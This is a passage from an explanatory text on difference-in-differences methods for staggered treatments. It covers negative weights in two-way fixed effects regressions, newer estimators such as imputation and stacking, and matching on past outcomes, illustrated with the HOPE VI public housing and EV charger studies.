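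Gardner gives a formula for the weights. Let $\bar{D}_g$ be the share of periods in which cohort $g$ is treated, $\bar{D}_t$ the share of areas treated in period $t$, and $\bar{D}$ the treated share of all observations. With cohorts of equal size, the weight on the effect for cohort $g$ in period $t$ is proportional to

$$(1 - \bar{D}_g) - (\bar{D}_t - \bar{D})$$

The early area is treated in two of three periods, both areas are treated in period 3, and half of all observations are treated. The early area's period-3 effect therefore has an unnormalised weight of (1 − 2/3) − (1 − 1/2) = −1/6. The same calculation gives 1/3 for its period-2 effect and 1/6 for the late area's effect. Dividing each by the sum of all three, 1/3, gives final weights of 1 for the early area's period-2 effect, −1/2 for its period-3 effect and 1/2 for the late area's effect.

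Negative weights therefore fall on the long-run effects, those for early starters in late periods. As a result, the regression tends to understate effects that grow over time and overstate effects that fade. Borusyak and colleagues found such an overstatement when they reanalysed a study of how much US households spent out of tax rebates. The original regression gave a large weight to spending in the first week and negative weights to some later weeks, when the response had largely died away. The estimates from the reanalysis were about half as large as the benchmark figures.

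Differences in effects between cohorts distort the coefficient less than growth in effects over time. If the early area's effect were 3 in both periods, the coefficient would be 3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, the plain average of that effect and the late area's effect of 1. But the assumption of constant effects is hard to defend for a rebuilt estate that takes years to fill, or for any treatment that people have to learn to use.

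*Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) found that, in a study of countries that abolished primary school fees at different dates, about 26 per cent of the treated country-years had a negative weight. An analyst can compute these weights without looking at outcomes, since they depend only on which countries were treated when. The paper suggests dropping the last years of data, or keeping only a fixed number of years after treatment for each country, until no treated observation has a negative weight. These checks are useful, but positive weights can still be very unequal, and Borusyak and colleagues show that cutting the sample to a fixed window around treatment doesn't remove the underlying problem.

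### What a never-treated area adds

Now add a third area that never starts treatment and has an outcome of 0 in every period. Each effect can then come from a comparison with an untreated area:

- The early area gained 1 between periods 1 and 2 and the never-treated area gained 0, so the early area's period-2 effect is 1.
- The early area gained 3 between periods 1 and 3 and the never-treated area gained 0, so its period-3 effect is 3.
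- The late area gained 1 between periods 2 and 3 and the never-treated area gained 0, so its effect is 1.

The old regression still doesn't recover the average effect. On the three areas its weights are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so the coefficient is 1 and the largest effect gets no weight. Borusyak and colleagues show that, when every area appears in every period, no weight is negative if and only if the never-treated areas have at least as many observations before the first start date as the eventually treated areas have untreated observations from that date on. Here both numbers are 1, so the smallest weight is zero.

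The home sales example from the start fails this condition, although it includes a never-rebuilt group. That group has one observation before 2021, and the cohort rebuilt in 2023 is still untreated in 2021 and 2022. With groups of equal size, the regression puts weights of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1 on the 2021 cohort's effects of 3, 5 and 6, and a weight of 0.5 on the 2023 cohort's effect of 4. The coefficient is 3.8, while the true average is 4.5.

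### When no untreated area is left

Without the never-treated area, we can't estimate the early area's period-3 effect. Both areas are treated by then, and the outcome is 3 in the early area and 1 in the late area. If both untreated outcomes would have been 0, the effects are 3 and 1. If a slump would have lowered both to −2, the effects are 5 and 3. The data are consistent with both cases, so we can tell only that the early area's effect is larger by 2. The same problem prevents us from estimating the late area's effect, leaving only the early area's period-2 effect.

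Borusyak and colleagues give the general rule that, without never-treated units, the data can't identify any average effect at event times equal to or beyond the gap between the earliest and latest start dates. In the two-area example the gap is one period, so only event time 0 is available. In the home sales example without the never-rebuilt areas, the gap is two years, so an analyst could estimate the 2021 cohort's effects in 2021 and 2022 but no effects for 2023.

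A regression may still produce an estimate if the analyst replaces $\beta$ with separate coefficients for event times 0 and 1. With only the early and late areas, the estimate at event time 1 is 3, which is correct only because both areas have a first-period effect of 1. If the late area's first-period effect were 2, the estimate would be 2, while the true effect would still be 3. The regression gets its estimate by assuming that the first-period effect is the same everywhere. Methods that allow effects to differ give no estimate here, as they should. Any evaluation of AI tools risks the same shortage of comparison units once nearly every firm uses them.

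### Methods that compare only with untreated areas

Several methods avoid forbidden comparisons. They differ mainly in which untreated observations they use and in how they average the effects.

The **group-time average** approach of Callaway and Sant'Anna, $ATT(g,t)$, produced the three correct effects above. The analyst then has to choose weights for averaging them. Averaging over the three treated observations gives 1.67. Averaging within each area first gives 2 for the early area and 1 for the late one, or 1.5 overall. Both are legitimate, and a reader can check either against the separate effects. The method needs only the weaker version of parallel trends, but every estimate for a cohort depends on a single base period. If the cohort's sales were unusually low in that year, all its estimated effects will be too large.

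**Interaction weights.** The London and Promise Zones studies used the estimator from Abraham and Sun (2018), *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. It keeps the regression but estimates a separate coefficient for each cohort at each event time. It then averages the coefficients at each event time, weighting each cohort by its share of the treated units observed at that time. The comparison units are the never-treated ones or, if there are none, the last cohort to start treatment. When every unit appears in every period and the regression has no covariates, the estimates for each cohort are identical to Callaway and Sant'Anna's with never-treated comparisons.

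This method is attractive because an analyst can fit everything in one ordinary regression. But it doesn't use the untreated years of areas that start treatment later as comparisons. If 95 of 100 areas eventually start treatment, every estimate uses only the other five for comparison.

Borusyak and colleagues and Gardner both use imputation, which fits area and period constants to the untreated observations and uses them to predict the outcomes treated areas would have had without treatment. Butts extended this procedure to handle spillovers. In the three-area example, all six untreated observations are 0, so the predictions are 0 and the effects are again 1, 3 and 1.

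Imputation is more precise because it uses all the untreated data. Borusyak and colleagues prove that no other linear unbiased estimator is more precise if the errors have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Real outcomes rarely meet that condition, since a good year for an area often follows another good year. In their simulations, the alternative estimators had standard deviations 1.3 to 3.6 times as large when the condition held, and imputation kept most of its advantage when they relaxed it. In the tax rebate data, confidence intervals from Sun and Abraham's estimator were 2 to 3.5 times as long as those from imputation. However, imputation requires the stronger version of parallel trends.

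Borusyak and colleagues prove that every linear estimator that remains unbiased however the effects vary can be rewritten as a form of imputation. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* describes the link to Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which fills in the outcome a treated area would have had without treatment, using its outcome in the base period plus the average change since then in the comparison areas.

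**Stacking.** The analyst builds a separate dataset for each cohort, containing that cohort and its untreated comparison areas over the same years, then joins the datasets and runs one regression with separate area and period constants for each dataset. Each cohort's comparison is easy to inspect, and already treated areas cannot serve as comparisons. Liu and Zhao use stacking for their main estimates of the effect of cafés on London house prices.

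However, Gardner shows that the weight the regression gives each cohort depends on the size of its dataset and on how much treatment status varies within it. Suppose a cohort of 10 areas and a cohort of 100 each have the same 100 comparison areas and the same number of years before and after treatment. The small cohort gets about 15 per cent of the weight, although it contains 9 per cent of the treated areas. If effects were larger in the small cohort, the stacked estimate would exceed the average effect on treated areas.

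The table includes one more method, for treatments whose dose changes over time:

| Method | Comparison units | Usual baseline for effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group-time averages | Never treated, or all not yet treated | Last period before treatment |
| Interaction weights | Never treated, or the last cohort | Last period before treatment |
| Imputation | All untreated observations | Average of all periods before treatment |
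| Stacking | Usually never treated | Last period before treatment |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | Same starting dose, not yet changed | Last period before the first change |

When there are no other characteristics to adjust for, the choice of method often matters less than the number of methods suggests. Shen, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the effect on homicides of Castle Doctrine laws, US state laws that widen the right to use lethal force in self-defence, in *An Anatomy of Event Studies*. Interaction weighting and two other robust methods gave identical estimates before adjustment.

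Shen and colleagues also traced how much each state and year contributed to the old event-study regression. For one of its estimates, 12.9 per cent of the information came from observations that belong in the comparison only if effects start late and then fade. Only 8.5 per cent came from the treated states whose outcomes the estimate was meant to measure. Readers cannot see these shares from the published coefficient.

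### Treatments that change in dose

The methods above assume that treatment is either on or off and never stops, but many policies vary in intensity or end. A city can fund a neighbourhood programme generously one year and cut it the next, and a firm can give a tool to a fifth of its staff before extending it to everyone. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille surveyed the 100 most-cited articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2015 and 2019. Of the 26 that used a two-way fixed effects regression, only four had an on-off treatment that never reversed.

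In *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) define the event as the first time a unit's dose changes. They compare that unit with others that started at the same dose and whose dose hasn't changed yet. If the treatment is on-off and staggered and the estimates aren't adjusted for characteristics, this gives the same results as Callaway and Sant'Anna's method with not-yet-treated comparisons.

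The estimate is harder to interpret when the dose keeps changing. In one example, one unit has doses of 0, 4 and 1 over three periods, another has 0, 2 and 3, and a third stays at 0. The estimate one period after the first change mixes the effect of going up to 4 and then down to 1 with the effect of rising to 2 and then 3, so it isn't the effect of any single dose.

They therefore recommend also plotting the dose itself. In the example, the average dose is 3 units above its starting level in the period of the change and 2 units above it one period later. Dividing a weighted average of the outcome effects by a weighted average of these dose changes gives a total effect per unit of dose, including effects that arrive later. If the outcome effects were 6 and then 9, equal weights would give 15/5 = 3 per unit.

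The method changed the conclusions of a study of US bank deregulation. The original estimates showed that deregulation quickly increased lending but that the effect soon vanished. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille instead found a small initial effect that grew over time. However, the method requires comparison units with the same starting dose, so there may be none if every unit begins at a different level.

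### False trends before treatment

The older event-study regression replaces $\beta$ with a separate coefficient for each event time, which lets effects grow over time, but each coefficient is still common to all cohorts. Abraham and Sun show that if effects differ across cohorts, the coefficient for one event time can also pick up effects from other event times. The coefficients before treatment may then differ from zero even when parallel trends and no anticipation hold.

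The three-area example is large enough to show it. Fit the regression with event time −1 as the base. The coefficient at event time −2 comes out as

$$0.4 \times (\tau_{E2} - \tau_{L3})$$

This coefficient is for a period before treatment, but it consists entirely of effects after treatment. Both effects are 1 in the original numbers, so the coefficient is 0. If the late area's effect were 2, the coefficient would be −0.4, and on the plot the treated areas would appear to have been gaining on the never-treated area before treatment, even though every outcome was flat then.

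The error can also hide a real difference in trends. Suppose the late area's effect is 2 and its outcome really fell by 0.4 between periods 1 and 2. The error would cancel the fall, and the plot would show zero, as if the trends were parallel. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) therefore concludes that this regression can't test parallel trends when effects differ.

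Choosing start dates at random doesn't fully solve the problem. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) shows that random timing may remove the negative weights on the effects a coefficient is supposed to measure, but the coefficient can still pick up effects from other event times. Even if a city rebuilt areas in random order, those rebuilt during a housing boom could gain more than those rebuilt in a slump.

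A separate problem arises when there are no never-treated units and the regression includes every event time except −1. Borusyak and colleagues give an example with one area treated in period 2 and another in period 4, where each area's outcome equals its event time. Treatment may have had no effect while both outcomes rose by 1 each period, or there may be no common trend and treatment may have caused the entire path, including changes in anticipation of it. No regression can distinguish these explanations. Statistical software often responds by dropping one of the event-time indicators, which can produce an arbitrary slope in the plot.

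Their remedy is to test trends using only untreated observations, separately from estimating effects. In the three-area example, neither the late area's outcome nor the never-treated area's changed between periods 1 and 2, so the difference between their trends is 0 whatever the treatment effects are.

### Why the plots have different base periods

The newer methods keep treatment effects out of the pre-treatment coefficients, but their default plots are not interchangeable, as the earlier example of a steady drift showed. The plots use different baselines, partly because the methods estimate the missing outcome differently.

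Callaway and Sant'Anna's method compares neighbouring periods by default, but it can use a universal base period instead. Roth cites Callaway's argument that the default may make anticipation easier to spot.

Imputation has no equally simple alternative. It predicts outcomes after treatment using all the data from before treatment. If the analyst uses the same predictions for earlier periods, they compare each outcome with a prediction fitted partly to that outcome. If the analyst holds some earlier periods back, the predictions for those periods use less data than the post-treatment predictions.

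Roth considers measuring every point relative to the average of all pre-treatment periods. When all treated units start together, this gives the traditional plot shifted up or down. The pre-treatment points then average zero by construction, so readers should look at their slope, not at whether they lie around zero. Measuring the points before and after treatment differently also affects sensitivity analyses that use the size of the pre-trend to judge the effect.

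Software updates can also change the plot. When Roth first ran the comparison in January 2024, the R package for de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method gave the same kinked plot as Callaway and Sant'Anna's. A later version gives a plot that matches the traditional one. An evaluator should therefore record the package version along with the base period.

### How much the bias matters in published studies

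The examples show that the old regression can fail badly, but not how often. Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in political science in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*. They found 102 articles from 2017 to 2023, in three leading journals, that used panel data to study an on-off treatment. Of these, 64 relied on a two-way fixed effects regression, and the team could reproduce the main result of 49.

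Re-estimating all 49 studies with imputation never changed the sign of the estimate. The new estimate was on average 1.02 times the original, with a median of 1.01, so the old regression wasn't biased in a consistent direction. But the ratio in individual studies ranged from about a quarter to more than double, and it was below 0.8 in 18 per cent of them.

With imputation, the number of results that were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level rose from 1 to 12. Bias is only part of the reason. The standard error was typically 8 per cent larger, and in the most extreme case almost three times as large. Many of the original results were also only just significant, which Chiu and colleagues take as a possible sign that journals favour significant findings. A small change in the estimate is enough to make such a result insignificant.

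Only 13 of the 49 studies had staggered adoption. In 27 the treatment could switch off again, and in nine all treated units started together. Chiu and colleagues could compare a wider set of estimators in 11 of the staggered studies. In three of these, at least one estimator gave the opposite sign from the original regression. The reversed estimates were tiny and insignificant in two of the three, but in the third they were much larger than the original estimate, and one was significant. That study also had missing data, which can lead to substantially different answers from estimators that would give the same answer with complete data.

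Judging by these counts, a complete reversal seems rare, although 11 studies are too few to say how rare. The typical result may not hold for rebuilt estates or new software, because the size of the bias depends on how fast effects grow and how many units remain untreated.

Chiu and colleagues found that failures of parallel trends were a bigger threat than the choice of estimator. In at least six of the 49 studies, the pre-treatment data made parallel trends look highly implausible. The researchers then tested which results would survive if the departure from parallel trends could change from one period to the next by up to half its largest change before treatment. Of the 42 studies with enough pre-treatment data, only eight still showed an effect different from zero. For most of the others, the data were too imprecise to rule out a departure of that size, but this does not show that the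 original findings were wrong.

They recommend reporting at least one of the newer estimators beside the old regression and investigating any difference between the results. A difference can come from effects that vary or from a failure of parallel trends. If the newer estimators disagree with one another, there may be too few untreated units, or some comparison areas may have been on a different trend from the treated ones.

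## Matching each treated area to comparison areas

Leaving out already treated areas doesn't remove bias from untreated areas that were already on a different trend. Cities mostly rebuild poor areas, and home sales there may rise or fall for reasons that hardly affect richer areas. With matching, the analyst compares each treated area only with untreated areas that resembled it before treatment.

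In the first invented example, sales rose by 6 per 1,000 homes in the rebuilt areas and by 3 in the comparison areas, so the estimated effect was 3. Suppose all the rebuilt areas are poor but only ten of the 30 comparison areas are. Sales rose by 5 in the ten poor comparison areas and by 2 in the other twenty, an average of 3 across all 30. If, without rebuilding, sales in the rebuilt areas would have risen by as much as in the ten poor comparison areas, the effect is 6 − 5 = 1.

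This estimate relies on conditional parallel trends, meaning that areas with the same characteristics $X$ would have changed by the same amount without treatment:

$$E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid D=1, X] = E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid D=0, X]$$

Matching allows poor and rich areas to have different trends, but the analyst has to know which characteristics matter and have data on them. A characteristic matters if it differs between treated and comparison areas and is related to how the outcome changes over time. Matching also needs overlap, meaning that there are untreated areas similar to the treated ones. For example, a city that rebuilt all its poorest areas has no untreated areas like them.

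### HOPE VI: a separate match for each grant year

HOPE VI was a US programme that replaced run-down public housing with new developments that mixed public housing and homes for people on higher incomes. Between 1993 and 2010 the federal housing department awarded grants to 262 projects, and public and private spending came to $17 billion. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, linked public housing records to tax returns so they could follow both the sites and the people who lived there.

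Their design depends on the programme having too little money to fund every eligible project. Only "severely distressed" projects were eligible, and 43.3 per cent of applicants never received a grant, so many projects in a similar state were left untreated. The average untreated project was still a poor comparison. Residents of projects that won grants had an average household income of $13,600 three years beforehand, against $21,910 in other projects, and 70 per cent of them were Black, against 38 per cent elsewhere.

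Chetty and colleagues first dropped untreated projects within a mile of a HOPE VI site, where the programme might have had spillovers. They also dropped untreated projects whose size had changed unusually over the study period, because related programmes may have affected them. This second rule uses information from after the grants, which can distort a comparison group if size and income move together. About 200 HOPE VI projects and 2,700 others remained. For each grant year $g$ they then did the following:

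1. Take the projects that won a grant in year $g$ and those that never won one.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which projects won. The predictors are average household income (once from housing records and once from tax records), the shares of White and Black residents, and the number of residents, all measured in year $g-3$. The predicted probability of winning is the project's propensity score.
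3. For each winner, choose the five never-funded projects with the closest scores. The same project can serve as a match for several winners.
4. Give each chosen project a placebo grant year, which is the real grant year of the winner it matches.
5. Fit the logistic regression again on the winners and their matches only. Give each winner a weight of 1 and each match a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its new score.

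The propensity score reduces several characteristics to one number, which makes close matches easier to find. The weights correct for the differences that remain. A match with a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and a match with a score of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, so the matches most similar to winning projects count most.

A project that never won a grant has no event time, so it needs a placebo year. If it matches a 1996 winner, its 1999 data count as event time 3. If it also matches a 2001 winner, it appears a second time with 2001 as its placebo year. Chetty and colleagues cluster standard errors by project so that the two appearances don't count as independent evidence.

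Finally, they stack the datasets for all grant years and run one regression:

$$y_{ns} = \sum_{j \neq -3} \beta_j\, 1(s - g_n = j)\, H_n + \delta_n + \lambda_{g_n s} + \varepsilon_{ns}$$

Here $y_{ns}$ is the outcome for project $n$ in calendar year $s$, $g_n$ is its real or placebo grant year, and $H_n$ equals 1 for winners. Each project has its own constant $\delta_n$. The constant $\lambda_{g_n s}$ is separate for each combination of grant year and calendar year, so the regression compares the 1996 winners only with the matches chosen for 1996. The base period is event time −3, the year in which the matching characteristics were measured.

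### How similar the matched projects were

Chetty and colleagues compared the winners with their matches on 15 characteristics from before the grants. Five of these were in the matching model, so similarity on them shows only that the matching worked. The other ten are more informative and include household size, the share of residents with a disability, and the adult incomes of children who had left the projects before rebuilding. One of the 15 differences was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, fewer than the 1.5 expected by chance. Using three or ten matches instead of five, or weighting the five equally, made little difference to the results.

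The gap in average income between winners and matches was also flat over the ten years before the grant. The tax data before 1998 cover only 1979, 1984, 1989, 1994 and 1995, so the earliest cohorts have data for only a few of those ten years. The flat gap is therefore better evidence for projects that won grants late in the programme than for those that won in 1993.

As another check, Chetty and colleagues replaced the matched projects with projects whose grant applications had failed, and got very similar estimates. This check has the same strength and weakness as Bryant's comparison with losing finalists. The housing department scored applicants partly on their ability to develop and manage housing, so if better-run authorities won and their projects were about to improve anyway, both comparisons would be biased in the same direction.

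### Effects on the place and effects on people

Average income on the rebuilt sites barely changed relative to the matched sites in the first three years, during demolition and construction. It began to rise after four or five years, as people moved into the new homes. Fifteen years after the grant it was $6,000 higher, a gain of 45 per cent relative to the matched sites. The poverty rate fell by 12 percentage points.

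A gain in an area's average income has two possible sources:

$$\text{change in average income} = \text{effect on a given resident} + \text{change in who lives there}$$

Suppose that 100 adults live on a site and each earns $13,000. After rebuilding, the site has 60 adults who earn $13,000 and 40 newcomers who earn $28,000. The average has risen 46 per cent to $19,000, although nobody's income has changed.

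Chetty and colleagues separated the two sources by following different groups of people:

| Group | Outcome | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All adults living on the site in each year | Average household income after 15 years | +$6,000 (45%) |
| Adults in public housing there the year before the grant, wherever they later lived | Household income | No change |
| Adults in public housing on the site in each year | Change in income since the year before they moved into public housing | No significant change |
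| Children who moved into public housing there after the grant | Household income at ages 29 to 30 | +$3,633 (16%) |

The result for the original residents is precise enough to rule out gains above 14 per cent. It doesn't show whether living in the new neighbourhood would have raised their incomes, because only 11.9 per cent of adults from before the grant still lived there five years later. The result for current public housing tenants helps answer that question, since they did live in the rebuilt neighbourhood. Together, the two results suggest that the 45 per cent gain came almost entirely from higher earners who moved into the new homes.

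### Why a flat pre-trend could not reveal this

Nothing in the years before the grant resembled the later change, because the homes that attracted higher earners hadn't been built. Average incomes on the two sets of sites could have followed exactly parallel paths for ten years, and would have continued to do so without the programme. The estimate of 45 per cent would then be right for the effect on the place, but it would not measure the effect on the people who had lived there.

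An area-level dataset can't correct this mistake, however many years it covers. If each of the 100 adults in the example had gained $6,000, the area's average would have followed the same path as it did when 40 newcomers arrived. Only records that follow individuals can distinguish the two cases. The rise in median income that Bryant found in Promise Zones could also have either explanation, because the survey covers whoever lives in a tract at the time.

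The 16 per cent gain for children raises a similar problem. Chetty and colleagues compare children who moved in after the grant with children who had left before it. The two groups came from different families, and some rebuilt sites screened new tenants more strictly, with credit or criminal background checks. The earlier group shows no pre-trend relative to the matched sites, but we can't tell from this whether the later families were comparable to the earlier ones.

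To check this, they predicted each child's adult income from family characteristics recorded on entry to public housing, and found no difference between rebuilt and matched sites. These characteristics explain only about 7.5 per cent of the variation in children's later incomes, so the families could still differ substantially in unrecorded ways. They therefore also compared children who moved into the same project in the same year but lived there for different lengths of time. Each additional year in a rebuilt project, compared with a matched one, raised adult household income by 2.77 per cent (standard error 0.80), which implies a gain of 14 per cent over the average stay of about five years. When they compared only siblings, each year raised a child's rank in the national income distribution by 0.495 percentiles, close to the 0.474 from the comparison across families.

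Children in projects that the authorities partly demolished but didn't rebuild saw no gain. Among children who lived near a rebuilt project but not in it, the effect was 86 per cent smaller at 0.2 miles and close to zero beyond 0.4 miles. Many of these neighbours went to the same schools as the children in the rebuilt projects, so better local schools can't easily explain the gain.

### How matching on past outcomes can create an effect

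Chetty and colleagues matched on average income, which is also one of their outcomes. Matching on past outcomes can produce an apparent effect where there is none, but many evaluators do it because areas with the same past outcomes seem likely to have the same future ones.

Suppose treated areas average 50 on some outcome, comparison areas average 40, both averages stay the same over time, and treatment has no effect. Within each group, half of the variation between areas is lasting and half is temporary, like a good year that doesn't repeat. The analyst matches treated areas to comparison areas that were also observed at 50.

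| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treated areas | 50 | 50 |
| All comparison areas | 40 | 40 |
| Comparison areas observed at 50 | 50 | 45 |

The matched comparison areas were 10 above their group's average of 40. Half of that gap was temporary, so they fall back to 45 on average, which is regression to the mean. The treated areas stay at 50 because that is their normal level. The matched estimate is (50 − 50) − (45 − 50) = +5, and the unmatched estimate is (50 − 50) − (40 − 40) = 0, which is correct.

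The error is the gap between the groups' average starting levels multiplied by the temporary share of the variation, here 10 × 0.5 = 5. It is zero if either the gap or the temporary share is zero, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

Daw and Hatfield (2018) showed that matching on past outcomes can bias an otherwise unbiased comparison. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, asked when matching is still worthwhile, given that parallel trends rarely hold exactly.

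### When matching reduces the bias

In the simplest version of Ham and Miratrix's model, each area has a lasting trait that the analyst can't observe. The average trait differs by $\delta$ between treated and comparison areas, and one unit of it adds $\beta_0$ to the outcome before treatment and $\beta_1$ after. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variation in the earlier outcome, among comparison areas, that comes from the trait and not from temporary noise. The biases are

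$$\text{unmatched: } (\beta_1 - \beta_0)\,\delta \qquad\qquad \text{matched on the past outcome: } \beta_1\,\delta\,(1 - r)$$

Without matching, the bias depends on how much the gap between the groups would have changed on its own. With matching, it depends on how much of the past outcome is noise. Matching has the smaller bias, or an equal one, when

$$r \geq 1 - \left|1 - \frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}\right|$$

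The invented example has $\beta_0 = \beta_1 = 1$, $\delta = 10$ and $r = 0.5$, which gives a bias of 0 without matching and 5 with it. Changing the numbers can reverse the ranking:

| Gap between groups without treatment | Reliability | Bias without matching | Bias with matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Grows from 10 to 15 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Grows from 10 to 15 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
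| Grows from 10 to 30 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 |

Matching on past outcomes can only make the estimate worse when parallel trends hold, but it helps when they fail badly, even if the past outcomes are noisy. In between, whether matching helps depends on how reliable the past outcomes are, which the analyst generally can't measure directly. Ham and Miratrix offer a rough way to estimate this reliability from several years of data before treatment.

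Matching on more years raises the reliability, because good and bad years partly cancel out. A reliability of 0.5 with one year becomes about 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three, so the bias in the first row falls from 5 to 3.3 and then 2.5. This assumes that temporary shocks in one year are unrelated to those in the next. If bad years tend to follow bad years, each extra year helps less. Close matches also become harder to find with more years.

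Matching on fixed characteristics, such as racial composition or size, is safer. It removes the bias from those characteristics and some of the bias from unobserved traits related to them. Ham and Miratrix recommend always doing it, but it can increase bias. If an observed characteristic biases the estimate by −4 and an unobserved one biases it by +4, the two cancel in the unmatched estimate, and matching on the observed one leaves a bias of +4.

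Ham and Miratrix applied their guidelines to a study of how a head teacher's departure affects pupils' maths scores, using data on 2,400 public schools in Missouri. Scores were already falling in schools that were about to lose their head teacher, so parallel trends failed from the start. The original researchers had matched schools on seven characteristics and six earlier outcomes. Ham and Miratrix concluded that the matching probably reduced the overall bias, and that this made the harmful effect on scores more credible.

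The formulas assume that an area's lasting traits determine whether it is treated. Suppose instead that the city draws a few areas from the same population as the comparison areas, choosing them because they were at 50 in one unusually good year. They too would fall back to 45 without treatment. The unmatched estimate is (45 − 50) − (40 − 40) = −5, and the matched estimate is (45 − 50) − (45 − 50) = 0. Whether to match therefore depends on why the treated areas were at 50, even when the data from the year before treatment are the same.

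### The years left out of the match

Outcomes from years that the analyst did not use for matching can help to tell these cases apart. In the table, the analyst matches on the outcome in 2020, treatment starts in 2021 and has no effect, and temporary shocks last one year:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (matched) | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated areas, if 50 is their normal level | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
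| Treated areas, if 2020 was a good year | 45 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Matched comparison areas | 45 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

In the first case, the gap between treated and matched areas is 5, 5, 0 and 5. The gap disappears in 2020 only because the analyst chose the matched areas to make it zero, and the gap of 5 in earlier years suggests that the 5 in 2021 is not an effect. In the second case, the gap is zero in every year, so matching has worked.

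An analyst who matches on all three years before treatment loses this check, because the gap is then close to zero in 2018, 2019 and 2020 by construction. It widens to 2.5 in 2021, which looks like a clean result. Simulations in *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) showed that a test for parallel trends on the matched sample doesn't reliably distinguish successful from unsuccessful matching. The paper recommends reporting estimates with and without matching, comparing matches on the level of past outcomes with matches on their trend, and checking how outcomes change around the start date. A sudden fall in the comparison group's outcomes just as treatment starts elsewhere is suspicious, because the comparison areas weren't treated.

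HOPE VI does well on this check. Chetty and colleagues matched on income in a single year, event time −3, so the other nine of the ten years before the grant can test the matches. Winners were poorer than other projects, so their matches had to be untreated projects with low income that year. If many matches had just had a bad year, their incomes would have been higher in the years on either side. The plotted gap between winners and their matches would then have peaked at event time −3 and been below zero in the other years, but it was flat.

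If the matched projects were recovering from a bad year, the programme's effect on income would look too small, so regression to the mean can't explain a gain of 45 per cent. It could hide a gain for the original residents, but the flat line makes this unlikely. This bias is even less of a concern for the children's results, because the matching model didn't include their adult incomes. Before rebuilding, these incomes were the same on average in winning and matched projects.

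### Matching to areas treated later: electric-vehicle chargers

HOPE VI winners could be compared with thousands of never-funded projects, but sometimes nearly every suitable comparison unit is eventually treated. De Silva, Clark and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Causal spillover effects of electric vehicle charging station placement on local businesses*, which uses mobile phone data to estimate how a new public charger affects visits to shops, restaurants and other businesses within 400 metres. In Manhattan, most businesses that resemble those near a charger are also near one.

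They therefore matched each treated business to one of the same type in the same borough that got a charger at least three months later. Among the candidates, they chose the one with the most similar recent change in visits, measured as average visits three to six months before the charger opened minus average visits one to three months before.

They compared this staggered matching with two ordinary methods, which draw matches only from businesses that weren't near any charger opened during the study. One of these methods uses the same matching rule. The other uses a propensity score based on local population density, roads, income, race, unemployment and earlier visits. The table gives the estimated change in daily visits:

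| Method | New York City | San Francisco Bay Area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staggered matching | +28.5 | +7.9 |
| Ordinary matching, same rule | +24.9 (not significant) | +7.2 |
| Ordinary matching, propensity score | −3.6 (not significant) | +7.9 |

Staggered matching chose comparison businesses that were more geographically mixed with the treated ones than ordinary matching did. De Silva and colleagues measured this with Moran's I, a statistic that is close to zero when the two groups are mixed together and close to one when they sit in separate clusters. In Manhattan it was 0.18 with staggered matching and 0.71 with ordinary matching, and the San Francisco figures were similar. The staggered matches in Manhattan also resembled the treated businesses more closely on local characteristics.

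De Silva and colleagues conclude that only staggered matching gives reliable results in a dense city, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The two New York estimates that use the same matching rule are 28.5 and 24.9, so the choice of comparison group mainly changed the precision. Only the propensity-score method gave a very different estimate, and it also selected matches on other characteristics. All three methods agree in the Bay Area.

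The event-study plots show no significant differences before the chargers opened, partly because the matching rule selects businesses whose visits changed by a similar amount over the previous six months. Only earlier months are a real test of whether the two groups were already following similar trends. De Silva and colleagues also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with the chargers' opening dates randomly shuffled. The estimates were 8.4 visits in New York (p = 0.112) and 1.3 in the Bay Area (p = 0.066). Neither is significant at the 5 per cent level, but they equal about 30 and 16 per cent of the main estimates. For New York shopping centres, the placebo estimate was 179 visits, larger than the real estimate of 118. The researchers suggest that this category had too few matched pairs.

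Staggered matching also requires that the order of the openings be unrelated to how visits would have changed without the chargers. If charging companies started with the streets where trade was growing fastest, visits to businesses near later chargers would understate how much visits near the earlier ones would have grown anyway. A matched business must also remain without a nearby charger for as long as it serves as a comparison, so a three-month gap between openings guarantees only three months of clean comparison.

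### One regression for all the matched cohorts

An analyst can match every treated unit carefully and still reintroduce bias in the final regression. *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation* (Liu and Vazquez-Bare, 2026) lists 22 papers in leading economics and political science journals that match first and then fit a two-way fixed effects regression. When treatment dates are staggered, this regression compares each cohort with its never-treated matches, but it also compares cohorts that were not matched to one another.

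Suppose the areas rebuilt first are poor and would have gained 5 sales a year without rebuilding, while those rebuilt later are richer and would have gained 2. Each cohort has suitable matches among the never-treated areas. But when the regression uses the later cohort as a comparison for the earlier one, it counts the difference of 3 sales a year as an effect of rebuilding. Unlike the bias in the previous section, this error occurs even if rebuilding has the same effect in every area and year. It also occurs when the later cohort is still untreated.

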